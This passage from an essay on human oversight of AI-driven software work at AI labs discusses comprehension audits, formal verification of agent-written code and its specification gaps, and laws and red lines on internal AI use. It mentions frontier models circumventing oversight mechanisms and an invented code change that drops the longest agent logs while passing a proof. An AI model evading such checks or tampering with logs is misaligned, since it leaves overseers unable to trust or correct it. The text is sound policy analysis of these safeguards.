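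Teams might also learn to pass audits by cramming or memorising AI-written explanations. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, but a team that expects audits could prepare all the time. That might not matter much, because a team that knew its code well enough to answer detailed questions would have most of what the audits are supposed to protect.

The auditors' independence is a more serious problem. Few organisations have the expertise, there are few leading labs to audit, and an auditor may depend on a lab for income or access. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits by outsiders whom the lab doesn't choose, with a review board to supervise them. METR's agreement with Anthropic suggests a further safeguard. Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's report, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether the report's conclusions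 depended on it.

Some staff may fear that the audits will turn them into scapegoats. Bodkin and colleagues would keep the results out of performance reviews and make managers responsible for fixing the problem. An engineer whose poor answer held up a launch might still feel blamed.

A more basic objection is that AI reviewers could make human understanding unnecessary. Bodkin and colleagues reply, as they do for code review, that people should stay involved until someone shows that AI oversight is adequate. This reply doesn't show how much protection human understanding provides.

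### Proofs that need no reader

Some checks can work without anyone reading the code. A test runs a program on particular inputs, but a function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs. Testing a billion pairs a second would take nearly 600 years. A mathematical proof can cover all of them. In formal verification, someone writes a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do, and a proof that the program does it. Another program, called a proof checker, checks every step and rejects invalid ones. People therefore don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, which makes the method attractive for code written by AI agents.

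These proofs used to take years of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. For some libraries, Claude first had to fix bugs it found.

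Each proof covers only the property in its specification. The proofs for a library for RISC-V processors show that certain test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. These programs are single-threaded, meaning they carry out one sequence of instructions at a time. The proofs don't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, and they don't rule out wrong answers.

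Someone therefore has to check that the specification requires the right thing. The invented change to the log-copying program would satisfy a specification that the program must never crash, so a valid proof could certify a program that discards the longest logs. A better specification would require the program to copy every log unchanged. A person can review that requirement much faster than sixty lines of code, but someone has to think of it first.

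Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes an earlier project that avoided writing a new specification for every task. People define a "task-level specification generator" once, and it supplies the specification for every task of that type that agents complete. The company used this approach to translate between Rocq and Lean, two languages for writing proofs, and reports a 350-fold speedup over manual verification. The human work stays constant as the number of tasks grows, but a mistake in the generator could affect every task, so it deserves very careful reading.

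Formally verifying large programs is expensive, even with AI's help. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests that the lower-risk projects would verify widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, and says even those would probably take a lot of resources. At an AI lab, good candidates might include programs that enforce agents' permissions or copy their logs, because people can state precisely what those programs must do. But nobody knows how to write a formal specification for whether a dataset will make a model dishonest, or whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

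### What laws and company promises require

A reporting rule does not require a company to keep its human checks. The company could fully comply by disclosing that nobody reads the code its agents write.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a human check. The people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to understand it and to intervene or stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. But these duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The Act's high-risk uses include hiring and medical devices, but not writing code or running experiments at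 an AI lab.

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using those models internally, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". A company could meet this requirement without having a person review each change. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

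Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in 2026. Bodkin and colleagues cite it and a New York law among the rules that are prompting labs to adopt more formal procedures. But they found no published scheme that requires staff at a leading lab to show they understand their work before development can continue.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what companies must measure. They want standard reports to governments and outside auditors on how companies oversee internal AI systems and where they use them in high-stakes decisions. Governments could also place independent supervisors inside some companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission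 does at power plants. They also warn that governments could abuse stronger powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to work with independent evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic wants governments to require this. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither promise includes testing whether staff understand their work. Limits on access also affect how useful it is. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR assessed Anthropic without unrestricted access to its internal systems or unreleased models. Companies can also withdraw access more easily when it is voluntary than when the law requires it.

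### Doubts about red lines

Governments could go further by setting red lines, limits that trigger a strong response from developers or governments when someone crosses them. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading labs, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. The interviewees disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw practical problems.

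A measurable limit is hard to choose. One researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real danger. Even with a numerical threshold, such as Anthropic's twofold acceleration, METR and the company could disagree about an estimate of 1.97. Other researchers doubted that anyone could verify compliance. Some worried that a limit could come too early and block useful work, or come too late to prevent the damage.

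Almost all interviewees favoured more transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits. However, one former lab researcher saw an advantage in fixed limits, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The sample wasn't random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. The interviews also took place before agents took over most of the coding at leading labs, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

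The same difficulty applies to a law that protects human checks. An inspector could easily verify that a person approves every merge, but would need something like a comprehension audit to verify that the approver understood the change.
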